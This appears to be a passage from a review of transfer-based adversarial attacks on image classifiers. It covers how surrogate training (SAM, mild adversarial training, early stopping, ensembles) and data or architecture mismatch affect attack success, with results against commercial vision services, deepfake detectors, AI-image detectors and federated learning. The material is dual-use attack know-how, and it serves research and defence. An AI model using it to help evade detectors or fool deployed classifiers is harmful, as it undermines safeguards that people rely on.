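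Attacks from the two most accurate surrogates transferred by far the worst, and those from the least accurate one were among the best. SAM improved both accuracy and transfer, so high accuracy was not harmful in itself. A white-box attack with a budget of 8/255 would probably fool an ordinary VGG-16 almost every time, so the rates in the VGG-16 column roughly measure success relative to a white-box attack. Changing only how the surrogate was trained raised this relative success from about 0.16 to about 0.97.

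Across all their surrogates, victims and budgets, on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet), the correlation between surrogate accuracy and attack success was between −0.26 and 0.29. All the CIFAR-10 surrogates in the table scored between 92% and 97%, which leaves little room for accuracy to matter, so this doesn't mean that a bad classifier makes a good surrogate. In the example with two Gaussian classes, accuracy and alignment rose together because the amount of training data varied, whereas here the data were fixed and the training method varied.

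Yilin Wang and Farzan Farnia earlier reported that surrogates that generalise better produce more transferable examples. They improved generalisation by limiting the size of a network's weight matrices. Zhang and colleagues reply that this also limits the input gradient, so the improved transferability could come from a smoother surrogate rather than from better generalisation.

The more accurate surrogate also did worse in a test on ImageNet. A standard vision transformer, ViT-B/16, had 84.5% accuracy, and its adversarial examples fooled six convolutional networks between 24% and 50% of the time. A version trained with SAM had only 80.2% accuracy, but its examples succeeded between 41% and 75% of the time and did better on every victim. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SAM, because the standard version was pretrained on a larger dataset and the SAM version was trained only on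 ImageNet.

### Smoothness and gradient similarity

Zhang and colleagues explain their results by two properties. Gradient similarity is the gradient alignment R, averaged over the data. Smoothness describes how little the surrogate's own gradient changes as the input moves. They measure it by the average curvature

σ = E[λ_max(∇ₓ²L(x, y))]

where the matrix ∇ₓ²L records how each component of the input gradient changes with each pixel, and λ_max is its largest eigenvalue, the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. A smaller σ means a smoother model.

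Gradient similarity between the surrogate and the victim at the original image matters most for an attack's first steps, and a smooth surrogate keeps the initial gradient direction useful for longer. Smoothness should therefore matter more when the perturbation budget is large, and it did on CIFAR-10. Against a ResNet-50 victim, the correlation between smoothness and attack success rose from 0.54 at a budget of 4/255 to 0.75 at 16/255, while the correlation between gradient similarity and success fell from 0.91 to 0.76.

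Together, the two properties accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in success, depending on the victim and the budget. Adding the surrogate's accuracy and the white-box success rate on the surrogate raised this range only to 71–94%. The regression was evaluated on the same surrogates used to fit it, so these figures may overstate how well it would predict the success of a new surrogate.

Neither property is enough by itself. The gradient penalty produced much smoother models than SAM, yet SAM transferred better in 11 of 12 untargeted comparisons on CIFAR-10. On ImageNette, the gradient penalty transferred better in 11 of 12. These results complicate the advice from Demontis and colleagues to choose surrogates with low loss variance, which tend to be smooth.

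Copying the victim's training method can improve alignment and still weaken the attack. Against a VGG-16 trained with mixup, training the surrogate with mixup raised alignment (R) from 0.04 to 0.16, but the attack succeeded only 54% of the time, compared with 69% for an ordinary surrogate. Mixup mostly made CIFAR-10 models less smooth, which may have outweighed the better alignment.

### Why a little adversarial training helps

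Researchers had noticed before this study that attacks often transfer better from a surrogate with mild adversarial training than from an ordinary one, but that strong adversarial training does not give this advantage. Zhang and colleagues call this the "little robustness" phenomenon.

Adversarial training minimises the ordinary loss plus the largest increase an attacker can cause within the training budget ε. If the loss is at a local minimum with respect to the input, its gradient there is zero, and for small ε the largest increase is approximately

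½σε²

where σ is now the curvature at that input. The training therefore penalises curvature, and doubling ε makes the penalty four times as large. The assumption cannot hold exactly, since a gradient of zero has no direction to compare with the victim's. But the measured curvature did fall as the training budget grew.

Most of this improvement in smoothness came at small training budgets. Gradient similarity fell throughout, but slowly at first, so a little training gained more in smoothness than it lost in similarity. With more training, the models were already smooth and the loss of similarity mattered more. The best training budget varied with the dataset and the attack budget.

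Zhang and colleagues suggest that adversarial training reduces alignment because it changes the distribution the surrogate learns from. The perturbed photographs are not typical of the original data. They tested this with other methods that change the training data. Between ordinary ResNet-18 and VGG-16 networks, R was 0.141. It fell to about 0.04 when the ResNet-18 used mixup or CutMix, and to 0.05 when it used label smoothing, which makes the labels slightly uncertain. Cutout, which hides part of the image but keeps the label, reduced R only to 0.10. An attacker can therefore start with the right data and still weaken the shared-distribution condition during training.

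The clearest figures on how success varies with training strength come from attacks on three commercial image-recognition services. The surrogates were ResNet-50 networks for ImageNette, and the table shows untargeted success rates.

| Surrogate's training budget (ℓ2) | Amazon, 8/255 | Amazon, 16/255 | Baidu, 8/255 | Baidu, 16/255 | Alibaba, 8/255 | Alibaba, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
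| None | 9.4% | 13.4% | 30.0% | 53.8% | 18.6% | 52.2% |
| 1 | 9.6% | 24.0% | 38.2% | 60.4% | 35.0% | 82.6% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 16.0% | 22.2% | 53.4% | 15.6% | 60.0% |

A training budget of 1 gave the best result in every column. Even a budget of 5 is fairly small compared with the attack, since an ℓ∞ change of 16/255 to a 224 by 224 colour image can have an ℓ2 length of up to 24. The services' training data are unknown, so these results support the advice about training strength but don't test the argument about shared data.

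### Stopping early and flat minima

An attacker can also improve a surrogate by stopping its training early. *Going Further* (Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon, 2023) trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs, or passes through the data, and attacked nine victims after each epoch with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, was divided by ten after epochs 50 and 100. The average success rate peaked at 70.5% at epoch 53, then fell to 56.7% by the end of training. For every victim, success peaked between epochs 51 and 55.

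The timing of the peak in success depended more on the learning rate than on the amount of training. When Gubri and colleagues moved the learning-rate drop to epoch 75, 100 or 125, the peak moved with it. When they kept the learning rate constant, success levelled off without a peak. On ImageNet, success again peaked shortly after a drop for eight of ten victim models, but success against the two transformers stayed low and flat.

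A common explanation had been that networks learn robust features before non-robust ones, so stopping training early leaves a surrogate whose features are more robust. Gubri and colleagues tested this with the versions of CIFAR-10 that Ilyas and colleagues had built to contain mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. If the explanation were right, transfer should keep rising during training for a surrogate that learns only non-robust features and keep falling for one that learns only robust features. Instead, transfer from both surrogates peaked and then declined, much as it did for the ordinary one. This is evidence against the explanation, but it isn't decisive, because images meant to contain only robust features seem to contain some non-robust ones too.

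Gubri and colleagues instead point to how the loss changes with the surrogate's parameters. A small change to the parameters barely affects the loss at a flat minimum but raises it quickly at a sharp one. With a high learning rate, training bounces between the sides of a valley in the loss. After the rate drops, the network settles towards the bottom, and sharpness falls abruptly. As training continues, the network moves into a narrow minimum specific to it, and sharpness slowly rises again.

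Sharpness and transfer change at the same time, but this does not prove that one causes the other. SAM provides better evidence because it reduces sharpness directly. It raised average success on CIFAR-10 to 79.7% and removed the need to stop training early. Gubri and colleagues got even better results by having SAM search a neighbourhood twice as large as the largest normally used. Such large neighbourhoods reduced ordinary accuracy, so the best setting for transfer was not the best for classification.

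The averages below come from the success rates for individual victims, again with a budget of 4/255.

| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, nine victims | ImageNet, ten victims |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, fully trained | 57% | 18% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 71% | 20% |
| Slight adversarial training | 64% | 50% |
| SAM with a large neighbourhood | 86% | 49% |

Early stopping adds almost no computation, but it helped very little on ImageNet. SAM takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training and did much better on both datasets.

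Flatness in the parameters differs from smoothness in the input, so it is not obvious why it should help an attack that changes only the input. Alignment may be part of the answer. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, SAM raised R with an ordinary VGG-16 from 0.141 to 0.196. They speculate that a SAM network behaves somewhat like an average of many networks, but say the reason for its success is still poorly understood.

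### Two studies of robust surrogates

*Defense That Attacks*, the December 2025 benchmark, tested mild adversarial training on a larger scale. It used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as victims, each with and without adversarial training. The attack was run on 2,000 ImageNet images with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. Each step combined gradients averaged over several brightness levels with momentum, which carries over part of the direction of earlier steps. The table gives the victims' average accuracy, so lower figures mean better attacks.

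| Source of the adversarial examples | Standard victims | Adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Standard surrogates | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained surrogates | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Adversarially trained surrogates worked modestly better against standard victims and far better against defended ones, even though they were only 59% to 65% accurate on ordinary images. *Defense That Attacks* attributes the gain to adversarially trained networks relying on whole objects rather than fine textures, and so sharing more features with other models. Maps of which pixels influenced a DenseNet's answer fit that explanation, but a few example images are weak evidence for the cause.

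A November 2025 study seems to contradict this. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by accuracy under a strong white-box attack and picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking. They used these ten as surrogates to attack the other defended models. Across nine attack methods, the correlation between the surrogate's robustness and how well the attacks transferred ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, with no consistent direction.

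The December benchmark compared surrogates with and without adversarial training, but the November correlations covered only surrogates that already had a defence, so they can't show what happens when an ordinary surrogate gains some robustness. The first bit of robustness may help a great deal and more of it may make little difference. The correlations also come from only ten surrogates, so a correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Those ten were published models with different designs and training methods, and these differences could easily hide a moderate effect.

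A more serious conflict concerns ordinary, undefended victims. In tests by Fenaux and colleagues, undefended CIFAR-10 victims had an average error rate of 77% under attacks from undefended surrogates, but only 21% to 28% under attacks from three defended surrogates. On ImageNet, the figures were 57% for undefended surrogates and 30% to 32% for defended ones.

Training strength probably explains most of this. The surrogates in the December benchmark were trained against changes of only 2/255, an eighth of the attack budget. A PGD attack at 5/255 was enough to reduce the accuracy of one of them, a DenseNet-121, from 64% to 8%. Fenaux and colleagues chose their defended models from RobustBench, a public collection that tests resistance at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, and attacked with the same budgets. Their surrogates were much more robust relative to the attack, and an attack that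 often fails on the surrogate is less likely to produce an example that works on the victim.

One of their own results supports this reading. An attack called LGV trains the surrogate for a few more epochs at a high learning rate, then uses the networks produced along the way. Starting from the median and the most robust surrogates, it caused error rates of 92% and 95% in undefended CIFAR-10 victims, while no other attack from those surrogates exceeded 33%. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that the extra training removes the surrogate's robustness.

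### A different architecture trained on the same data

An attacker who has the victim's data may still not know its architecture, and a mismatch can make the attack much less successful. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, iterative FGSM on a ResNet-50 transferred to Inception-v3, another convolutional network, on only 17.7% of images, and to four vision transformers on 7.5% to 15.7%. A newer gradient-based method, GRA, raised these rates to 81.9% for Inception-v3 and 46.3% to 72.9% for the transformers. Much of the apparent effect of a mismatch therefore comes from using a crude attack that overfits the surrogate.

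The benchmark in *Defense That Attacks* shows how unevenly adversarial examples transfer between models. Examples from a standard DenseNet-121 reduced the larger DenseNet-201 from 74.8% accuracy to 8.5%, but a ViT-B/16 only from 83.8% to 53.1%. Examples can also transfer well between models with different family names. Those from EfficientNet-B0 reduced MobileNetV3-Large from 73.1% to 5.4%, probably because the two designs share components.

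A mildly robust surrogate seems to help most when its architecture differs from the victim's. Against standard victims, the adversarially trained surrogate did better than the standard one in 27 of 32 pairings, and four of the five exceptions involved closely related architectures. For example, the standard surrogate was better when DenseNet-121 was used against DenseNet-201 and when EfficientNet-B0 was used against EfficientNet-B7. This may be because related networks share fragile details that adversarial training removes.

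Gubri and colleagues found a similar split on ImageNet with their ResNet-50 surrogates. Surrogates trained using SAM with a large neighbourhood worked best against four ResNet-like victims and a VGG-19. Those given slight adversarial training worked best against a DenseNet, two Inception networks and two transformers. Attacks from the adversarially trained surrogate succeeded 17.4% of the time against ViT-B/16, compared with 4.0% for SAM.

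### Attacking several surrogates at once

Instead of guessing the architecture, an attacker can average the gradients of several surrogates. Suppose there are N surrogates, each with gradient alignment R to the victim and Rₛ to every other surrogate. If the attacker scales their gradients to the same length before averaging, the alignment between the average and the victim is

R√N / √(1 + (N − 1)Rₛ)

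Combining surrogates adds up what they have in common with the victim and partly cancels their individual quirks. With R and Rₛ both at 0.14, about the value for an ordinary ResNet-18 and VGG-16, four surrogates give an alignment of 0.23 and ten give 0.29. The alignment cannot exceed √0.14, or 0.37, however many are used. Variety matters as much as number, since ten surrogates that are more like one another, with Rₛ = 0.5, give only 0.19.

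LGV takes little compute to build an ensemble, because all the members come from one training run. In tests by Gubri and colleagues, it raised the average success rate of attacks built on a ResNet-50 surrogate on ImageNet from 18% to 54%. Against a separately trained ResNet-50, success rose from 44.5% to 93.3%. Against two transformers, it rose much less, from 1.8% to 5.0% for ViT-B/16 and from 3.3% to 6.5% for Swin. The ensemble closed much of the gap for convolutional victims but almost none of it for transformers, as one would expect if its members share the blind spots of a ResNet.

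A single well-trained surrogate can match such an ensemble. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255, the surrogate trained with SAM and the Jacobian penalty fooled a ResNet-50 on 81.2% of images. An LGV ensemble that started from an ordinary network and used SAM for the extra training fooled it on 79.5%. Zhang and colleagues also found that an ensemble can do worse than the surrogate it started from. When they continued training a SAM surrogate in the ordinary way, success fell from 76.8% to 70.8%.

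An attacker whose target may be a transformer probably needs a transformer among the surrogates. In *Defense That Attacks*, attacks built on a small standard transformer reduced ViT-B/16's accuracy to 33.9%, while attacks built on the three standard convolutional surrogates left it between 43.9% and 60.4%.

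## What happens when the surrogate's training data differ from the victim's

An attacker who cannot sample the victim's data distribution has to train the surrogate on something else. How much this costs depends on what differs, and it helps to keep five differences apart:

- Another sample from the same distribution. The two training sets may share some examples or none, and the shared-data argument allows for either.
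- Another source for the same task, such as cat and dog photographs from a different website.
- Another class balance, such as one cat for every four dogs instead of equal numbers.
- Other labels. A malware author may know that a detector sorts programs into families without knowing which families.
- Another domain, such as photographs of objects instead of places.

### Expectations from the two-Gaussian example

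The earlier example with two Gaussian classes gives a rough idea of how the first three should matter. If the surrogate and the victim, each trained on n examples, have a share h of them in common, they also have that share of their sampling noise in common, and the gradient alignment becomes

R ≈ (1 + hk) / (1 + k), with k = σ²d / (n‖μ‖²)

With the numbers used before and 250 examples per model, k is 1. R is then 0.5 if the two models share no training examples, 0.75 if they share half, and 1 if they share all of them. With 10,000 examples per model, R is 0.98 even without any overlap. Having the victim's own training examples should therefore help mainly when data are scarce.

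A different data source is harder to make up for. Suppose the surrogate's classes are centred on ν and −ν instead of μ and −μ, where ν is as long as μ but points in a different direction, with a cosine of ρ between them. As the training sets grow, R approaches ρ, and more data from the wrong source cannot raise it further. With ρ = 0.8, a surrogate attack with ε = 4 gives the victim an error rate of 88%, compared with 98% for a white-box attack. With ρ = 0.5, the error rate falls to 50%. Testing the surrogate on the victim's kind of data would understate the problem, because a surrogate with ρ = 0.8 still classifies about 95% of the victim's inputs correctly.

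In this example, class balance affects the position of the boundary but not the direction of the weight vector. If one class makes up 20% of the data, the best classifier keeps the same weight vector and moves its boundary towards the rarer class by (σ²/2‖μ‖) · ln 4, or about 0.35. A typical input is then 1.65 from the boundary if it belongs to the rarer class and 2.35 if it belongs to the more common one. This makes the rarer class easier to attack for both white-box and surrogate attackers.

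Training methods such as mixup also change a model's effective data distribution. Zhang and colleagues hypothesise that a surrogate trained on the unaltered distribution aligns better with victims in general, even when some of them were trained on altered data. The VGG-16 trained with mixup was an exception.

### Varying the overlap and keeping the rest fixed

Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, varied how many training examples the surrogate and victim shared while keeping the architecture and the amount of data fixed. They trained each model on half of the available examples, for instance 30,000 of the 60,000 MNIST digits. The overlap ranged from 0%, where the models trained on different halves, to 100%, where both trained on the same half, with three steps in between. They also varied how many classes the models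 shared, training each on 50 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes. The attacker could not query the victim, and the researchers measured success by the drop in the victim's accuracy on test images from the shared classes.

In the Gaussian example, R rises linearly with the overlap. Richards and colleagues, however, found that success did not follow the overlap in data or classes as one would expect, and that the pattern varied between datasets. A lack of shared data could reduce success significantly, but an attacker could not reliably tell by how much.

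Chance differences between training runs may partly explain this result. In the Gaussian example, plain averaging always gives the same weights for the same data, so full overlap means R = 1. But two neural networks trained on the same half of a dataset still differ if they start from different random weights, and these differences could easily hide a modest effect of overlap. The result doesn't refute the shared-data argument, which doesn't require shared examples, but it suggests that an attacker can't predict success from the amount of overlap.

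When the attacker doesn't know the victim's classes, the attack may cause errors that are easy to produce in the surrogate but that the victim can't make. For example, a perturbation that changes the surrogate's prediction from one breed of dog to another is useless against a victim that has learned only one breed. Richards and colleagues therefore modified PGD to hide a random selection of the surrogate's classes, compute a perturbation with the rest, repeat this several times and average the perturbations. They report that this lets the attacker estimate a lower limit on the attack's success. They also found that adversarial training of both models could raise the attacker's success rate, which they attribute to a kind of overfitting.

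There is even less evidence on how much data an attacker needs, and Suya and colleagues say the literature lacks experiments on it. They mention one attack whose success fell considerably when data were limited, but that study did not report how little data would make the attack nearly useless. The handwritten-digit tests are a rare exception to this lack of experiments, and in them the better surrogates lost little when trained on a fifth of the data.

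### The DUMB study: source, architecture and balance

In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) changed the three factors that DUMB stands for (dataset sources, model architecture and class balance), both separately and together. They used three two-class tasks: bikes versus motorbikes, cats versus dogs, and men versus women. For each task they collected one set of images through Bing and another through Google, removed duplicates and unsuitable images, and kept 10,000 images per set.

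They then trained three architectures (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-11) on each set at four class balances, from 50/50 to 20/80. This gave 24 models per task, and each served as a surrogate against all 24. They ran 12,960 tests in total, using seven standard attacks and six simple image edits, such as blurring.

The table shows the eight combinations and how well the seven standard attacks did in each. The number of pairs follows from the design.

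| Case | Image source | Architecture | Class balance | Model pairs per task | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | same | same | same | 24 | high (white-box, the surrogate is the victim) |
| C2 | same | same | different | 72 | high |
| C3 | same | different | same | 48 | low |
| C4 | same | different | different | 144 | low |
| C5 | different | same | same | 24 | high |
| C6 | different | same | different | 72 | high |
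| C7 | different | different | same | 48 | low |
| C8 | different | different | different | 144 | low |

"High" and "low" are relative here, because success also depended on the task and the attack. TI-FGSM, the only one of the seven attacks designed for transfer, performed best. On the task with men and women, its success rate was close to 100% in four of the eight cases. Alecci and colleagues describe the attacks across architectures as almost unsuccessful.

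Changing the architecture therefore reduced the attack's success much more than changing the image source. This seems to weaken the shared-data argument, because surrogates trained on the victim's own image source did badly if they had the wrong architecture. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) gives the plausible explanation that different architectures can learn different functions from the same training data.

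The choice of attacks probably made the architecture gap look larger. Most were basic methods that do nothing to avoid overfitting the surrogate, and newer methods transfer much better across architectures. Alecci and colleagues also set each attack's strength to maximise success on the attacker's own model, subject to a limit on visible damage. This tuning doesn't favour perturbations stronger than those needed to fool the surrogate, so they may have been too weak to fool a different victim. Simple edits beat the standard attacks in 24% to 30% of comparisons, depending on the task, mostly when the architectures differed.

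The two data sources were also fairly similar. Bing and Google index much of the same web, and Alecci and colleagues describe removing duplicates only within each set, so some photographs may be in both. Their statistical test of the source effect compares attacks from Bing-trained surrogates on Google-trained victims with attacks in the opposite direction. Both directions involve a mismatch, so the test doesn't measure how much a mismatch reduces attack success.

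The study also omits the most important test of the shared-data argument, which would use two separately trained models with the same source, architecture and balance. Its white-box case instead pairs each model with itself.

### Do shared starting weights explain the architecture result?

Alecci and colleagues describe their three networks as models for fine-tuning, which usually means starting from weights someone else has trained on a large public dataset. If they did this, two ResNet-18 networks in the study started with identical weights even when one learned from Bing and the other from Google, while a ResNet-18 and a VGG-11 could not have. The advantage of a matching architecture might then come partly from matching initial weights. Changing the data source would also seem to weaken the attack less than it would if the attacker and victim both trained from scratch.

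*Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) compared medical classifiers pretrained on ImageNet with ones trained from random weights. Attacks transferred substantially better between pretrained models in ophthalmology and radiology, but worse in pathology. Pretraining seemed to affect transfer in line with its effect on accuracy, which improved most in ophthalmology and not at all in pathology.

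This makes it plausible that pretraining influenced the DUMB results, but it does not show that identical weights caused the architecture gap. The medical results had the same pattern when the two architectures differed, and different architectures cannot share a full set of weights. Pretraining on the same images seems to have its own effect, which could have helped every pair in the DUMB study. Retraining the 72 models from random weights would test this directly.

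### Better classifiers, worse transfer

Attacks transferred worst between the bike classifiers, although these models performed best at their task, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) between 0.96 and 0.99. Attacks transferred best between the classifiers for men and women, which scored between 0.82 and 0.95. This seems to contradict the shared-data argument, in which good generalisation should help transfer.

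The distance between inputs and the decision boundary can reconcile the result with the argument. On an easy task, most inputs probably lie far from the boundary, so a perturbation of a given size fools fewer models, including the one it was computed on. Relative success need not fall. But an easy task also lets models reach high accuracy with different features, as the Gaussian example with two separate signals showed, and this would reduce relative success. Average success rates across three tasks can't distinguish between the two explanations.

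Some of the difference probably also comes from images that the victims misclassified before the attack. Alecci and colleagues kept only images that "the model" classified correctly. Since they tested each set of images against all 24 models, "the model" must mean the surrogate and not every victim, so some of the victims' original errors probably counted as successful attacks.

The results for class balance agree well with the Gaussian example. On the task with men and women, when the rarer class made up 20% of the victim's training data, TI-FGSM always succeeded on images from that class, whatever the surrogate's balance. Disguising an image from the more common class as one from the rarer class was extremely hard. This asymmetry looks like a property of the victim's boundary, so a white-box attacker would presumably see it too. However, Alecci and colleagues created the imbalance by removing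 images, so the effect of balance is not quite separated from the effect of dataset size. The 20/80 models learned from 4,375 images and the balanced ones from 7,000.

### Deepfake detectors on unfamiliar images

*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) applied the same scheme to five detectors of manipulated faces. It used three attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 9/255: PGD, FGSM and FPBA, which also changes the image's frequency pattern. The attacked images came from the FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF collections. The table gives the percentage of these images that the detectors misclassified.

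| Attacked images | Source of the gradient | PGD | FGSM | FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | The detector itself | 99.6% | 71.7% | 85.8% |
| FaceForensics++ | Another detector | 89.8% | 56.5% | 59.9% |
| Celeb-DF | The detector itself | 65.1% | 48.4% | 45.5% |
| Celeb-DF | Another detector | 66.7% | 49.2% | 51.5% |

Serrano and colleagues trained all five detectors on FaceForensics++, so the surrogates and victims had the same training data. Only the attacked images changed in the Celeb-DF rows. The fall from 89.8% to 66.7% therefore doesn't measure the effect of training the surrogate on different data from the victim's, and the study can't support the conclusion that attackers don't need access to the defender's data distribution.

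The 65.1% is a white-box rate, because the attack on each detector used that detector's own gradient. The relative success of PGD is therefore 0.90 on FaceForensics++ and 1.02 on Celeb-DF. When the models were trained on the same data, the surrogate attack came close to the white-box attack on familiar images and matched it on unfamiliar ones.

The second ratio is less reliable than the first. A ratio above 1 suggests a weak white-box attack, and PGD took only four steps here. The detectors were also much worse on Celeb-DF before any attack. Their AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random real image, was 0.80 on Celeb-DF and 0.95 on FaceForensics++. The success rate includes the errors they made before any attack, which pulls the ratio towards 1.

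Adversarial training also lost most of its benefit when the images changed. When Serrano and colleagues trained the detectors on PGD examples from several architectures, the average success of attacks from a different architecture fell from 68.7% to 14.4% on FaceForensics++, but only from 55.8% to 54.1% on Celeb-DF. All the attacks in this test were generated on the original, undefended detectors, so even the results labelled white-box do not measure how well the defended detectors would resist an attacker who had their parameters.

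### Detectors trained on different image generators

The training data did change in *Fragile Reconstruction* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied detectors that recognise AI-generated images by how well a generative model can reconstruct them, since generated images tend to leave a smaller reconstruction error than real photographs. It covered three detection methods (DIRE, LaRE² and AEROBLADE) and images from four generators, giving 12 detectors. White-box attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 reduced the accuracy of all 12 to nearly zero.

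Jiang and colleagues first trained the surrogate and the victim with the same method but on images from different generators. Nearly all attacks built on the surrogate still deceived the victim. The attacks also transferred widely when the two models shared training data but used different methods. When both the data and the method differed, the victims' average accuracy was between 49% and 52% for every pair of methods, though these averages include some models trained on images from the same generator.

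The attacks still worked when the surrogate and victim were trained on images from different generators, which suggests that shared features matter more than shared data. All three detection methods rely on reconstruction error, and a perturbation that disrupts it can affect detectors trained on different generators. However, the training sets were still similar, because the real half of each came from ImageNet and the prompts for the generated half came from ImageNet's class names. AEROBLADE uses training data only to set a threshold, so changing the data could have little effect on it.

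The attack was meant to make real images look generated and generated images look real. After a transferred attack, the victims tended to give every image the same label, which yields 50% accuracy on a balanced test set, whereas full success in both directions would yield zero. Relative success over both directions is therefore only about 0.5. For a forger who wants generated images to pass as real, the attack works almost every time or almost never, depending on which label the victim assigns.

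Jiang and colleagues looked for these default labels by feeding the detectors pure random noise. AEROBLADE classified all of it as real, while the DIRE detector trained on images from ADM, one of the four generators, classified all of it as generated. The transferred perturbations did more than add noise, however, since random noise with the same maximum size left DIRE about 85% accurate and LaRE² about 75% accurate on images from the generator FLUX.

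### A bound for federated learning

In federated learning, many participants, called clients, train a shared model without pooling their data. In each round, every client downloads the shared weights, trains on its own data and sends back the updated weights. A malicious client can use its own copy of the model as a surrogate for the other clients' copies. In *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) derived a limit on how far the victim's loss on an adversarial example can differ from the attacker's.

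The derivation follows the distance D between the two clients' weights. Let Δ be the difference between their class balances, found by adding up the absolute differences in each class's share of the data. For example, Δ is 0.6 if one client has two classes in equal numbers and the other has them in a ratio of 20 to 80. One training step of size η changes the distance to at most

D_new ≤ b·D_old + ηGΔ, with b = 1 − ητ + ηγ

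Here G is the largest gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, γ limits how fast that gradient changes as the weights change, and τ is the strength of a penalty that keeps each client close to the common weights. The first term carries over the existing distance, and the second adds the new difference caused by the class balance. Both clients start the round with the same weights, so D is zero at first. After m steps,

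D ≤ ηGΔ(1 + b + b² + … + bᵐ⁻¹)

Suppose the surrogate's weights are within a distance D of the victim's, and changing the weights changes the loss by at most K times the length of the change. The two models' losses on the same example then differ by at most K·D. If the class balances of their training data are similar, an example with a high loss on the surrogate must also have a fairly high loss on the victim.

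This is a simplified form of the result, with two apparent slips corrected. The published theorem adds the sum over steps, but the proof multiplies by it. The theorem also sums the signed differences between class shares, which always gives zero because each set of shares adds up to 1. The experiments use absolute differences.

The bound is weak support for the general shared-data argument. It depends on both models starting from the same weights, which an independent surrogate doesn't do. Two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order, so a large distance between weights does not prevent transfer. The derivation also treats the images within each class as equivalent for both clients, so the only mismatch it covers is in class balance. If γ is larger than τ, b is above 1 and the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps.

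Xiong and colleagues tested how the difference in class balance related to the gap in loss on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The rank correlation was above 0.4 on one dataset and above 0.5 on the other. Attack success also fell sharply as the distance between weights increased.

Yet the gap in loss made little difference for undefended models. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, their accuracy under attack was below 1% for both datasets, both architectures and all four attacks, even when the clients had uneven class balances.

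### Attacks between models with no classes in common

An attacker can make a victim predict a class that the surrogate was never trained on. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues grouped 150 ImageNet classes into 30 broader ones, then trained the surrogates on 15 of these and the victims on the other 15. In the easier split, both sides had some kinds of dog, cat and vehicle. In the harder one, the surrogates had all the dogs, while the victims had all the cats and most of the vehicles. A third test used surrogates trained on ImageNet's objects and animals to attack place classifiers trained on the Places365 dataset.

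The attacker first runs ordinary images from the surrogates' classes through the victim and records the labels it returns. If the victim labels many lizards as snakes, "lizard" can stand in for "snake". The attacker then perturbs an image until the surrogates assign it to the stand-in class. The first step takes a small number of queries to the victim, so this isn't purely a transfer attack, but computing the perturbation requires no queries to the victim.

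The table gives average results for selected class pairs under an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. The attack pushed both the surrogates' internal features and their final answers towards the stand-in class.

| Test | Class the attacker wanted | Stand-in class | Any wrong answer | The wanted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier split | Dog | Spaniel | 75.4% | 69.2% |
| Easier split | Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 75.8% | 65.3% |
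| Easier split | Large vehicle | Boat | 59.9% | 2.1% |
| Harder split | Large vehicle | Train | 60.8% | 44.8% |
| Harder split | Fungus | Fruit | 51.7% | 5.6% |
| Places | Campsite | Mountain tent | 88.9% | 59.5% |
| Places | Hot spring | Geyser | 83.7% | 6.6% |

Attacks, even targeted ones, can evidently transfer without shared labels. Transfer does require some overlap in features, and the best results were lower in the harder split than in the easier one, as one would expect if the two sides had fewer features in common. The victim's answers to ordinary images only partly predicted which attacks would succeed. Every pair in the table corresponded strongly by that measure, yet some almost never produced the wanted answer.

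The choice of attack mattered as much as the choice of classes. An attack that worked only on the surrogates' final answers produced "large vehicle" from "small vehicle" 6.2% of the time, less than a tenth as often as the feature-based attack. Final answers depend on the boundaries between the surrogate's own classes, which the victim may not share. The starting image also mattered. With "lizard" standing in for "snake", the attack succeeded on 84% of monkey images but only 32% of clothing images.

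Inkawhich and colleagues don't report white-box success rates for the victims. At this budget, a white-box attack on an undefended network would probably reach the target class nearly every time. If so, relative success was roughly 0.7 for the best pair in the table and 0.02 for the worst.

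## Victims fine-tuned from a public model

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so many organisations fine-tune a public base model on their own data. They may keep the fine-tuned model secret, but an attacker can download the same base model and use it as the surrogate without collecting any data. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) and *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) both consider such an attacker, who has a public image encoder but no access to the victim's task. An image encoder is the part of a model that turns an image into internal features.

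The base model and the victim share most of their training data, because fine-tuning sets are usually small compared with the base model's training set. The victim also starts from the base model's weights, a further similarity that the shared-data argument does not depend on.

### Why shared weights are a separate link

Let θ be the base model's parameters and θ + Δ the victim's parameters after fine-tuning. If Δ is small, the victim's input gradient is roughly

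∇ₓL(θ + Δ) ≈ ∇ₓL(θ) + MΔ

where M records how each part of the input gradient changes with each parameter. Suppose MΔ is r times as long as the base model's gradient, with r below 1. The angle between the two gradients is then at most arcsin r, so the gradient alignment satisfies

R ≥ √(1 − r²)

Even with r = 0.5, R is at least 0.87. This bound holds regardless of the base model's training data or how well the model generalises, as long as fine-tuning changes it only a little.

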